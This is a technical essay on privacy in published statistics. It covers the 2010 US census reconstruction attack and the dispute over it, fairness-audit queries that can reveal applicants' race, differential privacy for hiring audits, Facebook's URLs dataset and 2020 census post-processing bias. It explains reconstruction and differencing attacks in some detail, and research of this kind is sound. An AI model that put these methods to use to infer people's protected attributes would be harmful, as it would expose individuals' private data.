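None of the values can be negative, so those that add up to zero must each be zero. That makes *w*₁, *w*₂ and *m*₁ zero and leaves *m*₂ = 1, so the older man is the member of group B. A neighbour who knows that only one man over 40 lives on the block can now work out his group.

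Without the table of age by group, either man could be the member of B. Two reconstructions would fit the tables, and they would differ on two of the four residents. The attacker would still know that both women belong to A. A reconstruction can therefore be certain about some people but not others, which became important in the argument over the census.

### The experiment on the 2010 census

The Census Bureau protected the 2010 census mainly by swapping some households' records with those of households in other places. It considered the swapped file too sensitive to publish in full, so it released only a 10% sample and gave no location more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. Yet it also used the swapped file to produce more than 150 billion statistics, and published most of the tables for single census blocks, some of which have one resident.

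Abowd and colleagues, all Bureau employees or contractors at the time, tried to rebuild the swapped file from 34 of these tables, which contain about 5 billion statistics on 308.7 million people. They wanted each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). Two tables already gave the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands on every block, so the main task was to attach the right race and ethnicity to each person. Standard optimisation software found a set of records that fitted all the tables.

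They then calculated, for each block, the largest share of records on which any two solutions could disagree. In the toy block without its last table, this share is one half. Among real inhabited blocks, the share was zero for 70%, where 97 million people live. For each of these blocks, only one set of records with ages in bands fits the tables, and an attacker can confirm this from public data alone. For the country as a whole, no alternative solution could get more than 20.1% of the records wrong.

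One of the solved blocks, in Jefferson County, Alabama, has 16 residents, 12 Black and four White. Only one is a man aged 67 to 69, and the reconstruction gives his race as White. Someone who already had his name, address and age could use the census tables to infer his race and ethnicity.

Abowd and colleagues tested how often such an attack would succeed by matching the reconstructed records to two files of named people. One file came from four commercial data vendors and was fairly inaccurate. The other held the block, sex and age that people gave in the census, to represent an attacker with excellent information. The researchers counted a match as correct if the race and ethnicity agreed with the person's census answers before swapping. They also guessed race and ethnicity without the reconstruction, either by always choosing the most common combination on the block or by choosing at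 random in proportion to each combination's share of the block's population.

| Whom the attacker targets | Attacker's file | People correctly matched | Matches correct with reconstruction | Correct guessing the most common answer | Correct guessing in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial | 68.5 million | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone | Accurate | 208.5 million | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
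| Most exposed people | Commercial | 0.56 million | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed people | Accurate | 2.3 million | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The roughly 3.4 million "most exposed people" lived on blocks with only one possible reconstruction, differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity, and shared their sex and age band with nobody else on the block. With the accurate file, the attack matched 2.4 million of them, and 95.2% of those matches were correct. It found no match for the rest because swapping had changed the records on their blocks.

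### How many matches were due to chance?

The first two rows of the table are less alarming when one compares the attack with guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) raised this objection to an earlier version of the work in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person's block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity.

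Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, following the national distribution. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched someone on a block 52.6% of the time. Guessing that every resident had the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure.

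Abowd and colleagues object that this method lets several guesses match the same resident, which raises the rate. But their own comparison supports the main criticism. Across the whole population, reconstruction does little better than guessing the most common answer, and with the commercial file it does worse than guessing. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, calls such guessing a "simple inference non-attack" because the Bureau intends people to be able to infer a block's majority race. Under the leave-one-out test, most of the 208.5 million correct matches are not evidence that anyone's answers leaked.

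Population-wide averages hide what happens to people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours. When reconstruction finds a match for them, it is nearly always right about their race, but guessing the majority race almost never is. On blocks with fewer than ten people, Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation guessed age and sex correctly in only 2.6% of cases, while the Bureau matched just over 20% on all the characteristics.

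The same effect explains why heavy swapping barely changed the overall match rate. When the Bureau swapped half of all households in a test, the rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%, which Ruggles and Van Riper took as a sign that most matches were due to chance. Abowd and colleagues later looked at the most exposed people separately. With 5% of households swapped, 97.4% of these people's matches in the accurate file were correct, and with 50% swapped, 77.9% were. Heavy swapping gave them some protection, but most of the attacker's matches were still correct.

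### Is the reconstruction unique?

Muralidhar (2022) argues in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives the respondents different identities. If so, an attacker who finds one reconstruction has no reason to believe it is the correct one.

However, the number of solutions is a poor measure of the danger. A country with millions of blocks will have an enormous number of solutions even if each block allows only two, differing in a single record. The danger to a person depends on whether the solutions disagree about that person. Abowd and colleagues calculated that for 97 million people, all the solutions agree.

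But their certainty is about the swapped file, and swapping sometimes made that file wrong about the people living on a block. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 74.0% of the file's records match the real answers on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. An attacker who reconstructed such a block perfectly could still have about a quarter of its records wrong. This supports a separate point in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, 2023) that the quality of a reconstruction does not measure how many people an attacker can identify.

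Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argue that traditional methods, properly used, can prevent reconstruction, and that the geographic level at which an agency publishes exact counts matters more than its choice of method. The Bureau's results fit the point about geography, since the exposure comes from tables on very small areas. But the Bureau needs block figures for drawing voting districts, so it could not stop publishing them.

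### Ranking the reconstructed records

An attacker might not need a unique reconstruction. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, start with a random set of records and adjust it until its totals come close to the published ones. They repeat this many times from different random starts. Records that keep reappearing are more likely to be real, so the attacker ranks them by how often they appear.

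The true census records are confidential, so Dick and colleagues tested the method on artificial records released by the Bureau. They used 50 census tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents, and 300 blocks. When they ignored which block people lived on, more than 90% of the records in the top half of the ranking for a tract matched records in the artificial data. The method beat guesses from county, state or national data. It didn't beat guesses from a random half of the tract's own records, but an attacker who started with that half could improve on those guesses. The artificial data had oddities, including an unusual number of records that appeared exactly five times, so the comparisons are more reliable than the percentages.

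In *Database reconstruction does compromise confidentiality*, Keller (then a senior Bureau official) and Abowd welcomed this as confirmation of the Bureau's concerns. They argued that an attacker can harm people by recovering some records with high confidence, even without reconstructing the whole database.

Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues reran the experiments in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) and counted how many people shared each record. The top-ranked records were the most common ones, sometimes shared by hundreds of people, so an attacker could not link them to an individual. Records that appeared only once in the reconstructions were almost never unique in the data. The method also produced 4 to 48 times as many distinct false records as there were distinct real ones.

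Dick and colleagues replied that the main danger is attribute disclosure. If two men share the same record, learning it reveals facts about both, regardless of which record is whose. That is correct in principle, and it is why sharing a record with others protects a person's identity better than their secrets. But the more people share a record, the less any one of them contributes to the inference, and the closer it comes to a general fact about the neighbourhood. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the Bureau's own results for people unlike their neighbours.

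### What the dispute has settled

The Bureau's central result is mathematically settled: for 70% of inhabited blocks, the 2010 tables were equivalent to a list of the residents in the swapped file, with ages in bands. Anyone can check this with public data. National match rates are also clearly a poor measure of privacy, and the Bureau's researchers now compare the attack with guessing, as their critics had asked. The attack does far better than guessing for people who stand out on a small block.

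Researchers disagree about how likely a real attack is. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, finds no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that race, age and sex are not very sensitive and are often available elsewhere. Ruggles has also argued that a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. That argument is weaker now that an attacker can tell which blocks have only one solution. Abowd and colleagues point out that other census tables could expose more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more people in a flat than the lease allows. They did not try to reconstruct these facts.

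The Bureau responded in the 2020 census with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to the figures. When the Bureau's system was applied to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy for the most exposed people fell to about 22%, close to the rate for proportional guessing. People disagree about whether this protection was worth the loss of accuracy in the published figures.

### Fairness queries that reveal a person's group

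The census attacker had only what the Bureau had published, but a company that can request new fairness results can choose its questions. In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) consider developers who aren't allowed to see applicants' race but can submit models to a compliance team that is. The team returns only a parity metric for each model. The researchers note that an outside auditor could take the compliance team's place.

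A single question can reveal a person's group. Suppose the hiring company submits a model that selects only one applicant and asks for the selection rate of everyone outside group C minus the rate within it. The answer is negative if the applicant belongs to C (−1/50, or −2 percentage points) and positive if not (+1/9,950, or about 0.01 points).

An auditor would probably notice a model that hires only one person. The company could instead submit its ordinary model and a copy that changes one applicant's result from rejection to selection. The gap for the ordinary model is 11.4 points. The copy's gap is two points smaller if the applicant belongs to group C and about 0.01 points larger otherwise. Both models look reasonable and are almost equally accurate.

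To learn everyone's group this way, the company would need nearly as many queries as there are people. Hamman and colleagues found a way to use fewer queries when one group is small. They made copies of a model that scores people, with small random changes to the scores. Each copy's parity metric gives an equation in which the unknowns are people's groups. There are too few equations to solve in the usual way, but most people are not in the small group, so most of the unknowns can be written as zeros. A technique called compressed sensing looks for the solution with the most zeros.

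The researchers tested this on a standard dataset for predicting incomes, restricted to Black and White people, about 10% of whom were Black. For a test set of 100 people, 40 queries revealed everyone's race, while 25 queries gave 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. For 1,000 people, 400 queries were enough to reveal everyone's race. The copies predicted income with 86% accuracy on average, so they would not have looked suspicious.

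The number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to *k* ln(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of people, *k* is the size of the small group and ln is the natural logarithm. A smaller group therefore takes fewer queries to expose. In both successful tests, the researchers used about 1.7 times *k* ln(*n*/*k*) queries. If the same multiple were enough for the hiring audit, the company could expose all 50 members of group C among the 10,000 applicants with about 450 queries.

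Reporting the size of the gap without saying which group it favours gives little protection. The company could still sort people into two groups and would usually recognise the minority by its size. Metrics that count only qualified people leak less, because they reveal nothing about anyone else. The auditor could also test models on people whose records the company has never seen, although Hamman and colleagues warn that a different test set may not represent the people the model is meant for. They propose adding noise to the answers instead.

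### How far the census result carries over to an audit

A single audit report contains far fewer statistics per person than the 2010 census. The Bureau's experiment used about 16 statistics for every person. The basic hiring table has six counts for 10,000 people, and a separate table for each of ten job families would bring the total to only 60. Nobody could reconstruct the applicants' records from so few counts. According to *Anonymization*, a review of privacy attacks, there is no known documented success in solving such equations from real, predefined statistics other than the Census Bureau's own.

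The comparison is less reassuring for group C alone. If the auditor broke down its results by ten job families, two sexes and five age bands, there would be 100 combinations for 50 people. If the applicants were scattered at random, about three in five would be alone in their combination. The table would show the decision about each of them, with no reconstruction needed. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer's point about geography applies here too, because group C's protection depends first on how finely the auditor divides it.

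The danger also depends on what the reader already knows. An acquaintance who knows that an applicant belongs to group C can learn from small entries in a table whether that person got the job. The company already knows every decision but may want to learn who belongs to C. It can learn much less from the detailed table, because each combination contains about 100 applicants of all groups, and the company can't tell which one is from C.

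Repeated results could give the company this information. *Anonymization* describes some reconstruction attacks as less practical because the attacker has to know everything about everyone except the sensitive attribute. The company is in this position when an outside body holds that attribute for an audit. It has the applicants' full records, can change the model, and may receive new parity metrics after every change. An auditor who publishes once can concentrate on small groups in the tables. An auditor who keeps answering the company's questions also has to limit the number of answers or make them less exact, and check each one against all earlier answers.

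## Adding noise: differential privacy applied to audit results

Differencing works because published counts are exact. If the company adds a small random number to each count, a reader can learn very little from a difference of one between two reports. Statisticians have long protected data with noise, but they had no general way to work out how much was enough. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, provides one, and its privacy guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows.

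### What the guarantee means

Let *D* be a dataset and *D*′ the same dataset with one person's records added or removed. Let *M* be a procedure that turns a dataset into a published result and involves some randomness. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

The exponent ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1, one person's presence in the data can make a result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely, and at ε = 0.1, at most about 1.11 times. The formula also holds with the two datasets swapped, so that person's presence can't make a result less likely by more than the same factor.

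*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) explains ε by imagining an observer who tries to work out from the published results whether a certain person is in the data. If the observer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the person is in the data, they will detect someone who really is there at most about 8% of the time at ε = 0.5, and less than 14% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 3 the limit reaches 100%, so this form of the guarantee no longer restricts what the observer can detect.

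Like the leave-one-out test for disclosure, the guarantee does not cover what an analyst would have learned without the person's data. For example, Facebook "Likes" correlate with sexual orientation and political views. An analyst can discover that correlation under differential privacy and then apply it to anyone whose Likes are public. The guarantee also does not fully hide facts that appear in many people's records, as when relatives' genomes reveal something about a person who never gave a sample. For a group of *k* people, the protection weakens from ε to *k*ε.

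### How much noise the hiring table needs

The amount of noise depends on the result's sensitivity, which is the most the result can change when one person is added or removed. The hiring audit needs counts of the selected and rejected applicants in each of the three groups, six counts in all. Each applicant appears in exactly one count, so adding or removing a person changes one count by one, and the sensitivity is 1.

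The Laplace mechanism adds an independent random number to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. With a scale of 1/ε, the distribution's height falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from the peak. One extra applicant shifts the distribution for one count by one unit, so the probability of any published figure changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or 1.41 at ε = 1.

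The company might then publish 227 selected and 724 rejected applicants for group B instead of 228 and 722, and 10 and 40 for group C instead of 9 and 41. It can round the noisy figures to whole numbers, and the auditor can calculate rates from them, without weakening the guarantee. This holds for any processing that does not use the original data.

For a group of *n* people with selection rate *p*, the noise adds an error of roughly (√2/ε) × √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) / *n* to the rate:

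| ε for the table | Most that a reader's 50% belief that someone is in the data can rise to | Standard deviation of the noise in each count | Error added to B's rate | Error added to C's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.41 | 0.12 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.83 | 0.24 points | 4.7 points |
| 0.1 | 52% | 14.1 | 1.2 points | 24 points |
| 0.05 | 51% | 28.3 | 2.4 points | 47 points |

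The sampling error was already 1.4 points for B and 5.4 for C. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so at ε = 1 the total error for B stays at 1.4 points and the total for C rises only to 5.9. At ε = 0.1, C's rate is useless because the noise is often larger than the count of nine selections, and the published count can be negative.

For a selection rate of about 20%, the added noise exceeds sampling error in groups smaller than about 8.5/ε². That threshold is about 9 people at ε = 1, 850 at ε = 0.1 and 3,400 at ε = 0.05.

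Even light noise makes the four-fifths test unpredictable for group B. Its true ratio is exactly 0.80, so the noisy ratio is about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. With the noisy counts in the example, and A's rate still at 30%, the ratio is just under 0.80 and the company fails. More data of the same quality would not help, because a single selection decides whether the company passes, and differential privacy is designed to hide the effect of a single person. An auditor should report such a case as too close to call.

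The table above protects an applicant's presence in the data. But a colleague may already know that she applied and want to know whether she was successful. Changing her result lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so the limit for her result is 2ε. At ε = 1, a colleague who thought there was a 50% chance that the company rejected her could become 88% sure. The company would have to double the noise to give her result the same protection as her presence.

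### Noise in the totals or in each record

In this design, the company or an agency holds the true records and adds noise only to the totals. People who don't trust any holder can add the noise themselves. The survey *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) distinguishes this local form of differential privacy from the centralised one.

An auditor asking applicants whether they belong to group C, for instance, could have each of them answer truthfully with a probability of 73% and falsely otherwise. This protects each answer at ε = 1. Nobody can be sure whether any particular "yes" is true, but the auditor knows the probabilities and can estimate how many applicants belong to the group. LinkedIn's system for measuring racial disparities also uses randomised answers.

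Local noise makes the results much less accurate. About 2,700 of the 10,000 applicants would say yes, nearly all of them falsely, and the estimate of group C's size would have a standard error of 96 people, when the group has only 50 members. Adding noise to the total instead gives a standard error of 1.41 people. Local noise can work for a platform with millions of users, but not for a hiring audit with a small minority.

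### Repeated and more detailed tables

If the auditor could request the same table 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the results would reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 0.14 and reveal the exact counts. Every release therefore uses up part of the budget. Under the simplest rule, called composition, the values of ε add up, so 100 tables at ε = 1 give a total of 100.

An auditor with a total privacy budget of 1 and 20 tables to request can allocate 0.05 to each. B's error from noise is then 2.4 points, which raises its total error from 1.4 points to 2.7, so a gap of six points is barely distinguishable from chance. C's error from noise is 47 points, which makes its rate useless.

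Adding up the values of ε overstates the privacy loss. The holder can use less noise by accepting a tiny probability, δ, that the guarantee is weaker than stated. In *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism*, Karrer, Kifer and colleagues (2022) give the exact condition for noise that follows a bell curve to meet this guarantee. With a total ε of 1 and a δ of one in 100,000, 20 tables need noise with a standard deviation of about 17 per count instead of 28. B's error from noise falls to 1.4 points, but C's is still 28 points.

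Composition also limits the attack that Hamman and colleagues describe, which would need about 450 fairness queries to expose group C. If the auditor spread a privacy budget of 1 evenly over that many tables, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of 636.

Tables that cover different people do not use up the budget in this way. If each applicant applied in only one of the ten job families, all ten tables would use no more of the budget than one, because adding or removing a person would still change only one count. But every count gets the same amount of noise, however small the count is. With five group C applicants in a typical family, even ε = 1 adds about 24 points of error to their selection rate. Summing the ten families gives an error of 7.5 points for group C as a whole, compared with 2.4 if the auditor had asked for the total directly.

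Repeating an audit on the same people adds noise to every count. Looking at narrower groups, such as older women of one origin, leaves the noise the same but makes the counts smaller. An auditor who does both will soon have useless results. Auditors do better to decide in advance which few comparisons matter and request each at the broadest level that answers the question.

### Simulated audits with noisy tables

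Zaccour and colleagues tested noisy group tables on two models they trained on public data. One predicted which of 25,835 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years. The other predicted which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. In each simulation, they trained the model on 70% of the records and audited it on the rest, comparing two racial groups. They added Laplace noise with a sensitivity of 1 to the confusion matrices and varied ε from 0.01 to 10. Both models had fairly small racial disparities, so the researchers also created versions with large ones.

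They scored reliability in two ways, both by comparison with an audit that used exact data. First, they checked whether the auditor would reach the same conclusion, rather than see a disparity that did not exist, miss a real one or name the wrong group as disadvantaged. Second, they measured the share of noisy estimates that fell within the exact audit's 95% confidence interval.

Every estimate at ε = 0.5 fell within the interval when all the audit records were used, about 7,750 for parole and 66,500 for insurance. An auditor with only 1,000 records needed an ε of about 0.5 to be fairly safe from wrong conclusions, while an ε of 0.05 was enough with more than 5,000.

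"Reliable" here means that the auditor would usually be right about whether a disparity exists and whom it affects. Estimates of its size were much less accurate. With 1,000 records, ε = 0.5 and a large disparity, only 41% of the parole estimates and 8% of the insurance estimates fell within the interval. Noise was only part of the reason, since even with exact records, only about a fifth of estimates from insurance samples of about 2,000 fell within the interval.

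These thresholds also depend on the size of the groups. The smaller racial group made up 43% of the parole data and 21% of the insurance data, so a sample of 1,000 would normally include at least 200 of its members. Group C makes up only 0.5% of the hiring data, so at ε = 0.05 the noise adds 47 points of error to its rate, even though the audit covers 10,000 applicants, twice the 5,000 needed for that ε. Zaccour and colleagues warn against very low values of ε for unbalanced data and for groups defined by several attributes. An auditor should choose ε according to the size of the smallest group that matters rather than the total number of records.

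### Testing a platform through a noisy interface

*Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) proposes using noise in audits of how platforms deliver job advertisements. The auditor recruits volunteers whose race or gender it knows, and uploads an advertisement and a separate list of people for each group. The platform calculates a relevance score for each person, which predicts how likely they are to respond to the advertisement. It counts how many people in each group received each score, adds Laplace noise to the counts and returns them to the auditor.

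The noise prevents the auditor from learning an individual's score, which might reveal, for instance, that the platform considers someone a likely buyer of disability insurance. Volunteers would have to accept that the noise does not hide their group from the platform, which receives a separate list for each group.

Imana and colleagues calculated how many people such an audit needs. In their example, the auditor compares two groups across 100 possible scores and wants 95% confidence when checking that the probability of each score differs by no more than 20 percentage points between the groups. The audit needs 450 qualified people per group without noise and 1,879, about four times as many, with noise.

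That factor comes largely from the method of proof. Imana and colleagues split the allowed error equally between sampling and noise, and halving the allowed sampling error quadruples the sample needed. The same factor applies to every ε above 0.1, so it probably overstates the increase in sample size needed at ε = 1.

The permitted gap of 20 points is a more serious limitation. Imana and colleagues call it comparable to the four-fifths rule, but that rule concerns the ratio of selection rates rather than the difference between them. When group A's selection rate is 30%, a ratio of 0.80 is a gap of six points. With that permitted gap and two outcomes, selected or rejected, their formulas require about 2,800 people per group without noise and 12,200 with it, and group B has 950. The formulas are deliberately cautious, but detecting a small disparity requires a large audit even without privacy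 protection.

The proposal also assumes that the platform runs the same algorithm it uses in practice and reports the scores honestly. Imana and colleagues argue that legal penalties and the risk to a platform's reputation make this assumption reasonable, and that platforms also want to avoid accidental errors. One of their examples is a mistake in data that Facebook gave to researchers.

### Facebook's URLs dataset

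In April 2018, Facebook agreed to give academics data on how people used its platform so they could study its effects on democracy and elections. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that the academics who led the project expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty. The academics had thought that providing totals for each web link, vetting researchers and monitoring every analysis would protect users well enough. Facebook, which had recently paid a $5 billion privacy fine, took a stricter view of the law but accepted differential privacy, which King and Persily call "a technological solution to a political problem".

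The first full release covered 38 million links that users had shared publicly more than about 100 times. For each link, researchers could see how many people had viewed, clicked, liked or shared it. Facebook divided these counts by month, country, age group and gender, and for Americans also by political leaning, which it estimated from the pages they followed. According to Karrer and colleagues, this gave 33,201 rows for every link. Most of these rows were presumably for combinations with few or no views.

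Facebook protected single actions, such as one person viewing one link, because protecting everything a person had done would have required far more noise. It added enough noise to keep the guarantee strong even for a user who was more active than 99% of others and had viewed 51,914 links. The noise added to the view counts had a standard deviation of 2,228. Counting views alone, that user's guarantee was an ε of 0.349 with a δ of one in 100,000. People who had viewed more links got weaker protection.

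In a row with 2,228 views, the noise is typically as large as the count. When 10,000 such rows are added up, the positive and negative errors largely cancel, leaving an error of about 1% in the total. Facebook therefore left negative counts in the data. Kifer and colleagues note that replacing them with zeros would have biased researchers' estimates.

The dataset therefore worked well for large totals. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) followed 1,231 popular news sites over four years. They found that the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on widened in 2018 and again in 2020. The uncertainty from noise was too small to see on their graphs. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021) also reports that the noise was low enough to estimate reliably how popular different news sources were.

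Fraxanet and colleagues left out less popular sites because the noise would have overwhelmed the signal. They also couldn't tell whether a few very active users were responsible for the trends, because the dataset contained totals, not individual histories. King and Persily had acknowledged at the launch that the protection would obscure small groups and make some valid research questions impossible to answer.

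Researchers also had to change their methods. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, showed that an analyst who ignores the noise can understate or exaggerate a relationship, or get its direction wrong. Their correction removes this bias in linear regression and descriptive statistics but makes standard errors larger. They released software for it, which they say Facebook has adapted. The correction is possible because Facebook disclosed how it had generated the noise. Secret or improvised protections don't allow this, and *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) recommends that advertising platforms replace them with methods whose statistical effects an auditor can calculate.

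### The error that had nothing to do with noise

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the American data were badly incomplete. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had used the data for two years. Feinberg reported in The Independent that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published separately.

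In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with the corrected data. Fake news sites' estimated share of clicks fell from 10% to 7%, so the mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was. The corrected figure was still far above the 2.5% in a more representative sample, mainly because the data included only links with at least about 100 public shares. People are more likely to publicly share a fake news story than other links they see, so fake news was overrepresented.

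The random noise in the counts caused neither problem, and analyzing the noise could not have corrected them. A hiring company could likewise omit incomplete applications from its records, accidentally or deliberately, and still add exactly the noise it had promised. The auditor needs an independent figure to compare with the totals, such as the number of applications that a recruitment website forwarded to the company.

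Software can also add the noise incorrectly. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, warn that subtle programming errors often invalidate the guarantees of differential privacy software. Tests can find these errors but can't prove there are none, so Kifer and colleagues recommend publishing the code, which does not weaken the protection.

### Objections to noise

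Most applicants don't know what ε means, and a company could take advantage of that by quoting a reassuring number. The same value can also correspond to very different guarantees. If the hiring company protects each application at ε = 1, someone who applied for five jobs is protected only at ε = 5, which means their data could make a result up to 148 times likelier. Kifer and colleagues describe another loophole in guarantees like Facebook's, which apply to 99% of users. A company with a million users could add 99 million fake, inactive accounts, which would put all the real users in the unprotected 1%.

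The company can answer part of this objection by stating what it protects, over how many releases, and how far a reader's suspicion about one person could rise. An applicant can understand a rise from 50% to 73%. Whether 73% is acceptable has no technical answer. But rounding or swapping records also leaves some risk, usually without any figure that people could argue about.

Another objection is that the privacy budget runs out, so an auditor who finds something suspicious in the last table may have none left to investigate it. Kifer and colleagues suggest that separate research teams could each have their own budget if they sign contracts not to share results. That is little use to auditors who publish their findings, because anyone can combine the reports.

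Unlike a researcher who studies the same Facebook users every year, a hiring auditor sees mostly new people in each year's applicants. No earlier table has used their records, so an annual audit can start with a fresh budget for them. Within each year, the auditor could use half of a budget of 1 on the main table and keep half for follow-up. This would add 0.24 points of error to B's rate, which is tolerable, and 4.7 points to C's, which would nearly double the variance of C's estimate.

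The most serious objection is that noise hides small groups, which may most need an audit. This is true for strict privacy budgets and for long lists of tables. For a single table at ε = 1, however, group C's small size causes more than twice as much error as the noise does, so the auditor would still be unsure without the noise.

Combining several years of data reduces both errors. After four years with similar numbers, group C would have 200 members, and a single table at ε = 1 would have a noise error of 0.6 points and a sampling error of 2.7 points. If the selection rate were still 18%, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 23%, clearly below group A's 30%. But the auditor would have to withhold the yearly tables for group C to save the privacy budget for the combined one, so the first year's applicants would wait four years for a result.

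## The dispute over accuracy in the 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau protected the 2020 census with differential privacy. Census figures determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, where voting district boundaries run and how the federal government distributes at least $675 billion a year, so many people had reason to check what the added noise would do. The Bureau ran the new system on 2010 census data and published the results for comparison. This produced unusually detailed evidence on how noise affects real decisions. Much of the trouble came from changes the Bureau made to the figures after adding the noise.

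### From swapping to the TopDown Algorithm

In 2017, the Bureau decided that its older methods could not protect the next census against known attacks such as reconstruction, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). For the 2010 census, it had swapped households only with others that had the same number of adults and children, so swapping did not change any block's total or voting-age population.

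The replacement, called the TopDown Algorithm, keeps fewer figures exact. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, list them: each state's total population, which determines its seats in the House; the number of housing units on each block; and the number and type of occupied institutions, such as prisons and student halls, on each block. The algorithm can change the published populations of counties, towns and blocks.

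To produce the data that states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau first counts the residents of every area at six levels: the country, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. It counts them in several ways, from a total to a table of 2,016 types of resident, defined by voting age, Hispanic origin, race and kind of residence. It then adds a random whole number from a bell-shaped distribution to nearly every count.

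The noisy counts contradict each other, and some are negative. In post-processing, the Bureau therefore looks for whole, non-negative numbers close to the noisy national counts. It then looks for state numbers that are close to the noisy state counts and add up to the adjusted national numbers, and so on down to the blocks. The result is a file with one artificial record per person, from which the Bureau makes the published tables. Its existing software could work only from such records, so the counts had to be whole and non-negative.

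### How post-processing creates bias

The random noise averages out, and the Bureau publishes its distribution, so analysts can allow for it. Post-processing adds error that doesn't average out.

In a simplified example, a town has 20 residents from group B, all living on one of its five blocks. The Bureau randomly adds or subtracts 2 from each block's count, with equal probability. It then replaces negative counts with zero and adjusts the largest block's count so that the town's total remains 20.

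| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One set of noisy counts | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 22 |
| The same counts after post-processing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Average over many repetitions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

An empty block can end up with a count of 2 or 0 but never −2, so it gains one person on average. The four empty blocks together gain four people on average, and the occupied block loses them.

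The real algorithm is more sophisticated, but it has the same tendency. When the Bureau ran the final version on the 2010 data, blocks with no residents gained 2.7 people on average. Among blocks with at least 1,000 residents, the median error was a loss of 26.

Post-processing also moves people from racially mixed areas to uniform ones, because uniform areas have more empty categories and the noise can only raise a count of zero. The most uniform fifth of block groups gained 1.7 people on average, while the most mixed fifth lost 2.9. Abowd and colleagues reduced this shift by setting an area's total population before dividing it into categories. The average loss in the most mixed fifth of tracts fell from 0.26 people to 0.04, but the change made little difference to block groups.

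Differential privacy did not cause this bias. Abowd (2023), in *Noisy Measurements Are Important*, points out that the 2021 census of England and Wales had a similar bias. The statistical office there used another kind of noise but also removed negative values.

A company could make the same mistake in the hiring audit. Suppose each of the ten job families has five applicants from group C, and the model selects one of them in nine families and none in the tenth. The company adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 to the counts of selected and rejected applicants in each family, then replaces negative results with zeros, which inflates the small counts of selected applicants more than the larger counts of rejected ones. On average, the totals across families come to about 15.5 selected and 42.3 rejected, instead of 9 and 41. Group C's selection rate then appears to be about 27% instead of 18%, and its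 ratio to group A's rises from 0.60 to 0.89. The company would have hidden most of the disparity, perhaps unintentionally.

### How the privacy budget grew

The Bureau released its first two sets of demonstration data, in October 2019 and May 2020, with a total ε of 6. It then switched to bell-shaped noise and tried a budget of about 4.5. In April 2021 it published two versions, at 4.5 and 12.2, and for the real data it settled on 19.61. (These values come with a δ of one in ten billion, and they vary slightly with the method of calculation. Abowd and colleagues put the two April versions at 4.36 and 11.14.)

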